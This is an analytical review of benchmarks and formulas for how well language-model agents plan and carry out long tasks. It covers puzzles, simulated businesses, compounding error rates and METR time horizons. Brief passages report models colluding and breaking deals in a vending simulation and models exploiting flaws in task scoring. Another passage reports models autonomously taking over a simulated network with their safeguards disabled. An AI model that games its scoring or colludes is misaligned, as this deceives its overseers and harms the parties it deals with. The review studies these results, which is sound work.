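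*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) further supports the weaker version. The team at Google DeepMind asked Gemini 3 Pro to retrieve blocks from many towers and stack them in a given order. When each tower contained at most one wanted block, the shortest plan was simply to clear whatever was on top of the next wanted block, move that block into place and repeat. Gemini could produce shortest plans for more than 100 wanted blocks, and also managed large problems when the team rewrote the puzzle as abstract operations on a graph.

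The team then put two wanted blocks in each tower, so that the simple method no longer gave the shortest plan. Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues describe the model as following the theoretical optimum with "near-perfect precision", which seems too generous given these figures. Gemini evidently had a good method for one kind of problem and used a worse one when that method didn't fit.

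So the best reasoning models can now do more than retrieve plans. They can apply unfamiliar rules to large new problems and produce valid plans hundreds of steps long. It is much less clear how often they invent a method they didn't learn in training. They also use far more computing power than a classical planner, which finishes many of the same tasks in seconds on an ordinary processor.

### Plans too long to write out

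A model can get a plan wrong because it chooses bad actions, because it loses track of what its actions have done, or because the correct plan is too long to write. The success rate alone doesn't distinguish between these causes, and a well-known dispute in 2025 was largely about which of them was responsible.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder in small steps. One was Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third. The player moves one disk at a time and can never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ disks has $2^N-1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

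Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small versions of the puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As the models neared the point of failure, they wrote less reasoning, although they were well within their output limits. The Apple team suggested that current methods might be running into fundamental barriers.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test partly measured how much text a model could output. At about ten tokens per move, a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens runs out of space at around 12 or 13 disks, and the original experiments used more disks than that. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short. Lawsen instead asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet,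 got this right nearly every time in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for a firm result.

The objection is correct for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed all versions with more than 12 disks. But it doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the full list of 255 moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. The Apple team also found that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40. Saving space would explain a list that stopped early or was abbreviated, but not an illegal move before that point. The standard solution to Tower of Hanoi appears in many programming courses, so a model's ability to write the program shows little about planning.

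### Losing track of the state

Models' failures on Tower of Hanoi are more likely due to losing track of the disks than to bad planning. A simple rule determines every move, so the puzzle involves very little choice. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same point, which suggests that the main difficulty was probably in carrying it out.

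*BeyondBench* (2025) gives a clear example from Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without extended reasoning. On a seven-disk puzzle, its first 22 moves were correct. On move 23 it placed disk 5 on a peg that already held the smaller disk 3. It then continued with illegal moves and declared the puzzle finished at move 63, though the shortest solution takes 127. Its moves followed the right general pattern but no longer matched the positions of the disks.

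*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on Sokoban puzzles that involve almost no choice. Each puzzle is a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between, so the player only has to walk to the box and keep pushing. DeepSeek R1, GPT-oss 120B and GPT-5-mini wrote out their reasoning and had to give the exact sequence of moves, with a limit of 32,768 tokens for the whole answer. Their performance declined consistently once a solution needed more than about 25 moves.

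Monti and colleagues see this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far ahead a model can plan, but their own analysis suggests a more ordinary reason. Most errors came from miscounting the cells in the corridor, and in longer corridors the models often repeated the same reasoning until they reached the token limit. Having GPT-5-mini describe the puzzle to a classical planner improved the results only slightly. The planner usually returned a valid solution, but often for a corridor of the wrong length.

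A limit of 25 moves would also be hard to reconcile with the plans of more than 200 steps that Corrêa and colleagues found. They gave the models an explicit list of objects and relations, whereas models in SokoBench had to count identical characters in a text drawing. The two studies also used different models, so the format may not explain the whole gap. In any case, SokoBench measures how reliably a model keeps track of a simple situation and gives very little information about how well it chooses between plans.

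(Monti and colleagues did not find the drop in effort that the Apple team had reported. Their models kept writing more as the corridors got longer.)

### Choosing the wrong actions

River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, requires more real planning. Several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. Lawsen discovered that the versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, yet the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) criticises the test design for the same reason.

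This was a serious mistake, but the results for smaller versions don't depend on it. Shojaee and colleagues restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs and found that most models already failed with three, where the solution has 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke a rule after about four moves. Output length can't explain such early failures, and there isn't much to keep track of in so few moves. The team suspected the models had seen few examples of the larger versions in training, which would fit the retrieval view quite well. But these models are from early 2025 and are far behind the best ones now.

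In *HeroBench*, Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues (2025) tried to measure bad choices separately from bad execution. In their computer game, a character usually has to defeat a monster, and the model must write the full plan as a Python program before the character acts. The model has to work out which equipment would win the fight, trace each item back to its raw materials, count how many of each are needed, and plan visits to the right places in the right order. The required plans averaged about 40 actions at the easiest level and 940 at the hardest.

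Grok-4 solved the most standard tasks of the 24 models in the main results, at 91.7%, followed by GPT-5 with 83.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.9%. The hardest version also required the character to practise skills before using them and included tempting equipment that was impossible to build. Grok-4 solved 65% of these tasks, GPT-5 20% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 5%.

When the stronger models failed, it was mostly because they chose the wrong equipment. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the wrong equipment but made no other errors in 22.2% of all standard tasks. In 1.1%, it chose the right equipment but made a mistake in carrying out the plan. GPT-5's figures were closer together, at 8.3% and 5.6%. Weaker models tended to make both kinds of error in the same task. As models get better at following a long plan, more of their remaining failures seem to come from choosing the wrong plan.

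Goals that can't be reached are especially difficult. Valmeekam and colleagues added one impossible condition to each of 100 small Blocksworld problems. In the four-block example, such a condition could be that D must be on A, which would turn the tower into a circle. o1-preview recognised only 27% of these problems as impossible, and for 54% it wrote a full plan that couldn't work. When the names were random strings, it also wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

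In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness with tasks in ordinary English. They checked every action against a hidden formal model of the task. When the language models had to write the full plan in advance, the best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks. Across all the experiments, however, the systems recognised fewer than 10% of the impossible ones. Elaborate prompting methods used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a plain request and brought no clear improvement.

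One reason may be that judging whether a goal is reachable is a different skill from checking a step. Checking a step only requires comparing the action with the current situation, while showing that no plan exists requires an argument that covers every possible sequence of actions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked for such a difference in how models answered 1,040 planning questions. Two separate abilities explained the pattern of right and wrong answers better than a single one. The first, checking actions and predicting their immediate effects, improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second, judging whether a goal can be reached and what has to happen on the way there, barely improved.

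Huang and colleagues tested only open models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the largest models may well be better at this. If they aren't, the weakness would waste a lot of time in ordinary work. For example, the agent repairing the shop's sales program could reason correctly about each edit and still spend days looking for a ten-second solution that doesn't exist.

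## Planning while acting: tests with missing information and delayed results

An agent solving a formal puzzle gets all the rules and facts before it starts. Someone planning a trip has to look up most of this information, and someone running a company may learn only months later that an early decision was bad. Language-model agents make more mistakes under these conditions, and the tests so far suggest that late and unclear feedback is harder for them to handle than missing facts.

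The definition of a plan has to change as well. With full information, a plan can be a fixed list of actions. When the agent can't see the whole situation, it has at each step $t$ only an observation $o_t$, such as this month's sales, which may not reveal that half the customers are about to leave. It therefore needs a policy, a rule for choosing the next action from everything it has seen and done so far:

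$$a_t=\pi(o_0,a_0,o_1,a_1,\dots,o_t).$$

A good policy also has to account for results that arrive late. If customers leave in June, the cause might be a price rise in March or a competitor's new product in May, and the agent has to decide which before it can respond sensibly.

### Gathering facts before committing

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 travel tasks and 120 shopping tasks. For a trip, the agent searches databases of trains, flights, hotels and attractions, with about 7,700 records per task, and writes an itinerary timed to the minute with a full budget. For shopping, it fills a cart, accounting for sizes, delivery times and coupons. Sometimes a more expensive item lowers the total because it qualifies for a discount. The researchers adjusted the data so that each task has exactly one best solution.

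In January 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, got 35.0% of the trips and 54.2% of the shopping carts completely right. It did much better on individual parts of the trip tasks, passing an average of 88.5% of the eight categories of common-sense checks, such as opening hours and correct costs, and meeting all of the user's personal requests in 83.3% of tasks.

The low score for complete trips is roughly what one would expect from ordinary mistakes spread across a long plan, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to combine correct pieces into a coherent whole. If the model passed each category independently at the average rate, it would get everything right in about $0.885^8 \times 0.833 \approx 31\%$ of tasks, slightly below its actual score.

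The team examined 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. The most common problems involved the plan as a whole, such as overlapping appointments or a missed combination of coupons. The agent also overlooked limits that the user hadn't mentioned. For example, it booked a flight for four people when only two seats were left. Searching more thoroughly seems to help, since models that made more tool calls generally scored higher. GPT-5.2 made about 224 calls per trip.

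DeepPlanning measures how well agents deal with missing facts, but their mistakes do little harm because they can check and correct an itinerary as often as they like before handing it in.

### Getting stuck

Wrong turns matter more in the game that *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) adapts for language models. The player has to get from one Wikipedia article to another by following links, in at most 30 clicks. At each step the model receives the titles of the current page, the target and the pages it has already visited, plus up to 50 links. It can't see a map of how the articles connect, so it has to guess from general knowledge where a link will lead.

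Gemini 3.1 had the best results in the 2026 study. It won 96% of easy games, where the shortest route takes three or four clicks, but only 29% of hard ones, where it takes seven or eight. (There are no human results for the hard games. On a set of popular public games, which were easier than the study's easy level, three leading models won every time and took fewer unnecessary steps than people did.)

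Models usually start sensibly by heading for a broad topic, such as a country, but they struggle when their first idea fails. In one hard game, Gemini 3 was looking for Rojhuwas, a village in India, and had reached the page for Rewari, the main town of the right district. It reasoned that the page for the subdistrict, Bawal, would list the village. That page didn't, so the model went back to Rewari and spent most of its remaining moves switching between the two pages.

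Gemini 3 revisited at least one page in 86% of hard games and won 10% of those, while it won every hard game in which it revisited none. Part of this association arises because a lost game always lasts 30 clicks, which gives the model more chances to revisit a page. The prompt also left out the model's earlier reasoning, so the model had to work out from a list of titles why it had visited each page. A scaffold that kept notes would probably reduce the looping. But the models nearly always mentioned in their reasoning that they had been to the page before, and they often made the same choice again.

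*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem when agents have to discover the rules themselves. In one of its three environments, the agent moves around a grid marked with the letters A to E. Each letter changes the agent's score or energy according to a hidden rule. One letter, for instance, gives points only near the edge. The agent can restart and experiment before it submits an explanation of every letter. All five models in the study did worse than the human participants. The models tended to settle on an early guess and then explore too narrowly to find out that it was wrong.

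Luo and colleagues argue that the length of the task is the main obstacle. When they increased the number of hidden rules from one to five, GLM-4.5's score fell from 34.4% to 5.6% of the available points. But each rule also added 20 available points, so the agent earned about 6.9 points with one rule and about 5.6 with two, three, four or five. The agent seems to discover the same small amount however much there is to find, rather than breaking down steadily as tasks get longer. Giving it more moves didn't reliably help.

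### Running a company

In simulated businesses, agents face hidden facts, late feedback and lasting consequences. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a company with $200,000, eight employees and six possible clients, and the goal of making as much money as possible in a simulated year. The agent chooses contracts and assigns staff to them. Repeated work for the same client builds trust, which can cut the work needed on later contracts by up to half. About a third of the clients offer attractive fees, but the amount of work at least triples once the agent accepts, and missing the deadline costs 35% of the advertised fee.

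The agent can see only its last 20 turns, so it has to keep track of bad clients in a notes file. Of the 12 models in the April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 did best with an average of $1.27 million, followed by GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with $1.00 million. About half of the models finished with less than they started with. A simple program that always took the highest-paying contract went bankrupt in all three of its runs.

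The best models kept useful notes. Opus 4.6 had usually identified the bad clients by about turn 25, although in one run it later accepted a contract from a client on its own blacklist. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for whether the staff could meet a deadline and a rule to take one task at a time, but on the next turn it accepted four contracts without inspecting them. It averaged about seven contracts in progress over the run. Better staffing or more careful selection could have prevented most of its contract failures.

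He and colleagues describe this as a gap between reasoning and execution. This is probably partly right, but every agent had standing instructions to run several tasks at once when possible. Sonnet's own rule contradicted those instructions, so the model may have followed them against its better judgement.

Vending-Bench 2 is a simpler business test, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and has to find suppliers, negotiate prices and deal with late deliveries. Futurism reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned a starting balance of $500 into just over $8,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) gave an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the later one apparently comes from a version in which three models ran competing machines. Andon Labs,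 which created the test, reported in *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (May 2026) that this model did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

*Vending-Bench 2*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, cites an estimate from Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year. This figure is a calculation, and real people might well earn less.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is the hardest of these simulations. The agent starts a software company with $1 million and no customers, and runs it for 500 days. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds product development and negotiates with large customers. It can't directly see the budgets or standards of the 26 customer groups. Competitors keep raising those standards, and the cost of a decision often comes weeks before any benefit.

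| | Cash at the end of the best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based program | $15.8 million | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |

The table shows the top four of 16 models in the mid-2026 results. The other 12 also ended even their best runs with less than the million they started with, and four of them went bankrupt in every run. The rule-based program kept its prices fixed, concentrated on a few customer groups and adjusted its computing capacity to recent demand.

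The comparison with such a simple program is somewhat unfair to the agents, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings for the program in the simulator and reported the best, while an agent had to discover a good strategy during the run that counted. Turning $1 million into $12.6 million in 500 days is also hard to call mismanagement. The bankruptcies are better evidence of weak planning, because they show that even the strongest models couldn't reliably repeat their success.

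The better agents did look ahead. Claude Fable 5 wrote code to forecast its cash under several assumptions about how many customers would leave, and its notes contained plans for different outcomes. It kept revising its strategy until late in the run. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first but became passive once it had some savings, and by the middle of the simulation it had lost all its customers.

### The best-looking next step and the best first step

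Wang and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning isn't planning, and they offer an explanation for failures like these. They model such reasoning as a greedy policy, which scores each available action by how good it looks now and picks the one with the highest score.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a company has time for two jobs, and its choice of first client determines which jobs it can get next:

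```
Start
├── Client A: $10,000 now
│   ├── next job: $3,000    total $13,000
│   └── next job: $2,000    total $12,000
└── Client B: $6,000 now
    ├── next job: $12,000   total $18,000
    └── next job: $2,000    total $8,000
```

A greedy agent takes client A and can end up with at most $13,000. An agent that looks ahead works backwards from the second job:

$$V(A)=10{,}000+\max(3{,}000,\,2{,}000)=13{,}000$$

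$$V(B)=6{,}000+\max(12{,}000,\,2{,}000)=18{,}000$$

It therefore starts with client B. Considering more options at each step doesn't fix the greedy method. If three other clients each offered $9,000, an agent that kept only its three best-looking first moves would drop client B before finding out about the $12,000 job. Wang and colleagues prove that however many candidates the agent keeps, there is some problem in which it discards the best path at the first step.

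The proposed remedy, FLARE, is a search procedure around an ordinary language model. For each promising action, it simulates what could happen over the next few steps. The model compares and scores the resulting paths, and FLARE uses the scores to update its estimate of how good each path's first action is. The agent then takes only the best first action and repeats the process from the new situation, so a mistaken forecast doesn't commit it to a long series of bad steps.

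The main tests used questions that an agent answers by following connections through a database of facts. The researchers also constructed traps, meaning first steps that look good but lead somewhere bad:

| Method | Took the trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Several best-looking paths | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
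| Short look-ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

On the hardest of the three question sets, FLARE raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 71.8%. When the researchers forced every method to take the correct first step, the methods did about equally well, so most of the difference between them came from that step.

This is good evidence that greedy agents fail and that look-ahead helps them, but much weaker evidence that reasoning models are greedy. The experiments used Llama 3.1 and versions of GPT-4o, which are old by late-2026 standards and weren't trained to write long chains of reasoning. In a text-based household game, FLARE raised an agent's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%, but an agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE. Training can evidently provide most of what FLARE adds, at least in that game.

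FLARE also needs a way to predict each action's result. In the example, suppose client B offers the $12,000 job only with probability $p$, and otherwise only the $2,000 one. Starting with B is then worth $8{,}000+10{,}000p$ on average, which beats client A only if $p$ is more than one half. An agent with no idea what $p$ is has to find out, perhaps by trying a small job with a new client first, because it can't learn $p$ by thinking further ahead. YC-Bench and CEO-Bench have many unknowns like this, so better look-ahead alone would probably help less there than in Wang and colleagues' tests.

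### Why long technical tasks can go better

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Even so, the task was long, much of the information was hidden, and no designer had planted a way in. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can't plan over long stretches.

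Timing partly explains the contrast with the simulated companies. The CEO-Bench results predate GPT-6, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which went bankrupt in two of its three CEO-Bench runs, never completed the institute's network either. A GPT-6 model might run a company much better. But agents were already finishing long software jobs when the CEO-Bench models were losing money, so something besides timing must also contribute to the contrast.

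The simulation's length doesn't seem to be the main problem. When Chen and colleagues shortened it to 50 days and told the agents to maximise cash over that period, every model they tested still finished with less cash than it started with. An agent could presumably have kept most of its money by spending very little.

A more important difference is the speed and clarity of feedback. A command on a computer usually works or returns an error within seconds. A price change in CEO-Bench affects revenue over weeks, while competitors and the wider economy also change. In an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the competitor made the simulation much easier.

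Mistakes also count differently. In many technical tasks, an agent can fail a hundred times and get full marks if the next attempt works. This was probably true of the undefended network too. In a company, each failed advertising campaign uses up money that the agent needs later, and a run of them ends the game. An agent that is good at trying things until one works could therefore be excellent at the first kind of task and poor at the second.

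Training probably widens the gap. Developers can run a coding task thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass the tests, but a year of running a real company produces one noisy result. Simulations could provide more practice, but an agent might learn the simulator's quirks. The scaffold also affects performance. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse in CEO-Bench when they ran in their makers' own coding tools, where they took far fewer actions per simulated day. Chen and colleagues suspect that instructions written for software engineering were the cause.

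AI research includes both kinds of work. An agent trying to make training code run faster gets a clear measurement within minutes or hours and loses little if an attempt fails. Choosing which research direction deserves a year of staff time and computing power is more like running the simulated company, and there is still little evidence that agents can do that well.

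## How small gains in reliability lengthen the tasks an agent can finish

An agent has to get many steps right to finish a long job, such as repairing software or running a company. Small error rates add up over those steps, so a small improvement at each one can make much longer jobs possible. This is the clearest way gradual progress could look sudden.

### The compounding formula

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, every step matters, and the agent can't repair a mistake. Its chance of finishing a job of $n$ steps is then $p^n$. The 50% length is the number of steps at which this chance equals one half:

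$$p^n=0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Step reliability | 50% length | Chance of finishing a 200-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 69 steps | 13% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 82% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 98% |

When $p$ is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so it is inversely proportional to the error rate. A rise from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single steps, but it cuts errors from one in 100 to one in 1,000 and makes the 50% length ten times as long. Someone who tested the agent only on the 200-step job would see it go from usually failing to usually succeeding.

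Sinha and colleagues use this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Going from 69 steps to 138 takes half a percentage point more reliability, and the next doubling takes a quarter of a point. They also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single answer while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the formula held exactly, Gemini's step reliability would be about 99.8% and GPT-5's about 99.99%, a difference that few short tests could detect.

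### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so METR measures a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing during each of those human minutes. Its chance of success then halves with every additional half-life, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

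$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task and $T_{50}$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

A constant risk also fixes how much shorter tasks must be if the agent is to succeed 80% of the time:

$$\frac{T_{50}}{T_{80}}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.8}\approx 3.1$$

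For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured task lengths of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 3.9, which Ord considered close enough to a constant risk given the noise. The fit is much worse for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) put its 50% length at 11 hours 59 minutes, and the figures imply an 80% length of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of about 10. With a constant risk, the 80% length would have been almost four hours.

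One possible explanation is that the risk falls as a run goes on. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the overall time scale, and $\kappa$ determines whether the risk changes over time. The risk is constant when $\kappa=1$ and falls when $\kappa<1$. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. At $\kappa=0.6$, the 50% length is 6.6 times the 80% length. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but their $\kappa$ was no closer to the human value.

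This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". If the rate declines during a task, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than the length at which they succeed half the time, and worse on shorter ones.

However, a falling curve can also appear when the risk on each task never changes. Suppose an agent attempts 80 tasks. It never fails on 40 easy ones, and has a 50% chance of failing every hour on the other 40. In the first hour it fails 20 of 80 tasks, or 25%. In the second it fails 10 of the remaining 60, about 17%, and in the third 5 of 50, or 10%. The failure rate falls because the hard tasks drop out sooner, not because the agent becomes more reliable.

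METR's results contain such a mixture. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its 50% length and never solved another third. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths are not enough to show that the risk of failure falls during a task. Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to separate the two explanations and found no evidence of falling risk. The risk seemed to rise for several leading models, but that conclusion depends on an assumption about long tasks that failed in Zhao's own experiments.

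METR's curve fitting probably accounts for much of Opus 4.6's gap. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which lowers the 80% length and raises the 50% length. To check this, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The 80% length almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% length fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. This reduced the ratio between the two lengths to roughly 4. Errors in the estimated task lengths also widen the gap, and a rough correction for them alone gives a ratio of 6.

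So the risk may fall, but the evidence for this is weak. Whether it falls matters most when a user needs very high reliability. For a model with a 50% length of 12 hours, a constant risk implies a 99% length of about 10 minutes, while a Weibull curve with $\kappa=0.6$ implies less than one minute. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fitted the data about equally well, but Ord notes that their 99% lengths differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't report a 99% length because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

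### When long tasks make each step harder

The formula also assumes that a step is equally difficult wherever it comes in a task, but Sinha and colleagues found that this often isn't true. In their running-total experiment, models that didn't write out their reasoning became less accurate over successive turns, even though each turn required the same simple addition.

To find out why, the team rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history was correct, so the length of the history wasn't the problem for them. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and making the model larger didn't fix this. A likely reason is that a language model learns to continue a text in the same manner, and a text full of mistakes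 usually continues with more mistakes.

Qwen3 models trained to reason in writing were just as accurate at turn 100 even when all their previous answers had been wrong. They worked out each new turn without referring back to those answers. Deleting the history also helped models that didn't reason, but deleting everything would work poorly for an agent, which needs to remember which fixes it has already tried.

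Reasoning doesn't make step reliability constant, though. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, chains of small calculations in which each result fed into the next. The 48-step chains began with the same 24 steps that made up the shorter chains. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop between 48 and 96 steps. The biggest single cause was the longer list of numbers in the prompt, though it added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

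When Zhao started Qwen3-8B again from the correct midpoint and asked only for the second half, its error rate went back to that of a short task. Splitting a long job into shorter ones can therefore help a great deal, provided something can confirm that the intermediate result is right. (These were arithmetic problems and fairly small models, so the size of the effect may be very different for a large agent repairing software.)

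### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The most unrealistic assumption is that any mistake ruins the job. When the agent working on the shop's sales program makes a bad edit, a test may fail a few seconds later, and the agent can undo the edit.

Suppose the agent notices and repairs a share $c$ of its errors before they do any damage. A step now ruins the job only if the agent makes an error and also misses it, which has probability $(1-p)(1-c)$. The 50% length becomes

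$$n=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln\left[1-(1-p)(1-c)\right]}\approx\frac{0.69}{(1-p)(1-c)}$$

With 99% step reliability and no repairs, the agent reaches 69 steps. If it repairs half of its errors, it reaches 138. If it repairs nine out of ten, it reaches 693, the same as if it had made only a tenth as many errors. If each repair takes ten extra steps, the agent that repairs nine out of ten errors does only about 9% more work.

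Some mistakes can't be undone. The agent might delete customer records that have no backup, or a simulated company might spend its last money on a failed advertising campaign. If one error in 20 is permanent, even an agent that catches all the others has a 50% length of only about 1,386 steps. Better checking can't increase that length, so the agent has to avoid permanent errors, for instance by backing up the records before it changes them.

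An agent may also miss its own errors for the same reason it made them. Sinha and colleagues found that asking models to check their previous answers didn't fully stop old mistakes from causing new ones. For code, running a test is usually a better check because the result doesn't depend on the model's understanding of the problem, though a test catches only the errors its designer thought to test for.

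### What longer runs cost

Longer runs can be disproportionately expensive because the scaffold sends the model the growing record of the run at every step. If each step adds 500 tokens and nothing trims the record, the model reads about 2.5 million tokens over a 100-step run and about 250 million, or 100 times as many, over a 1,000-step run. The cost usually grows more slowly than this because model providers often charge less for text the model has recently processed, and scaffolds can shorten the record. The model may also write more per step in longer runs. In one of Zhao's experiments, Qwen3-8B wrote 144 tokens per step on a 24-step chain and 195 on a 48-step chain, which made the whole answer 2.7 times as long.

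Failed attempts raise the cost of each success. On a task four times its 50% length, an agent with a constant risk of failure succeeds about 6% of the time and needs 16 attempts on average. With $\kappa=0.6$, it succeeds about 20% of the time and needs about five. Each attempt is also four times as long, so if the cost per hour of work stays the same, a success costs about 32 times as much as one at the 50% length with constant risk, and about 10 times as much with $\kappa=0.6$.

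This calculation is too favorable to agents in two ways. It leaves out the cost of checking every attempt, which can exceed the cost of computing if a person does the checking. It also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but on the tasks that GPT-5 never solved, further attempts would probably have failed too. Taking the most common answer from several parallel runs is also a poor substitute for reliable steps, since Sinha and colleagues found that it barely increased the number of steps a model could complete.

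### A jump or a steep curve?

Compounding alone produces a steep rise in the length of tasks an agent can finish. The 50% length is inversely proportional to the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles that length. Ord points out that the same holds for the 80% length or any other. If the error rate halves every seven months, all these lengths double every seven months.

The change looks more dramatic to someone watching a single job. As an agent's reliability per step rises from 98% to 99%, 99.5%, 99.75% and 99.875%, its chance of finishing a 200-step job rises from 2% to 13%, 37%, 61% and 78%. An employer who needs that job done might reasonably say that the agent suddenly became useful. But with the error rate halving every seven months, the whole rise takes 28 months, and anyone tracking the error rate could anticipate it.

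A sudden jump in task length would need a sudden large fall in errors, or in the share of errors that go unrepaired. The second is easier to imagine. A new checking tool that raised the repair rate from 90% to 99% would immediately make the length of task an agent finishes half the time ten times longer, if few of the remaining errors were permanent. Such an improvement is more plausible in programming than in a research project where it takes months to find out that an early decision was wrong.

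Some jumps may also come from measuring tasks by how long they take humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that tasks in METR's collection barely get harder for AI as their length increases from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's time horizon could rise quickly through the easier range without any unusual improvement in the model.

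Reliable steps are also of little use when the plan is wrong. If an agent finds a workable plan for 60% of tasks, its overall success rate is $0.6\,p^n$. Even if it carries out every step perfectly, it can't exceed 60% without getting better at planning.

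## The trend in task length and what a break in it would show

The length of the tasks an agent can finish roughly measures its planning and reliability together. METR has published such a measure, called the time horizon, since March 2025. On METR's tasks, which are mostly programming, the time horizon of the best models grew from about four minutes in 2023 to at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, and the doubling time fell from about seven months to about four. By then METR had almost run out of tasks that the best models couldn't do.

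### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. It has four steps:

1. **Time people.** METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and typically gets about four attempts at each task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.
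2. **Run the model.** The agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and tokens. A program scores the result, and staff look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.
3. **Fit a curve.** METR estimates how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. **Read off the horizon.** The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

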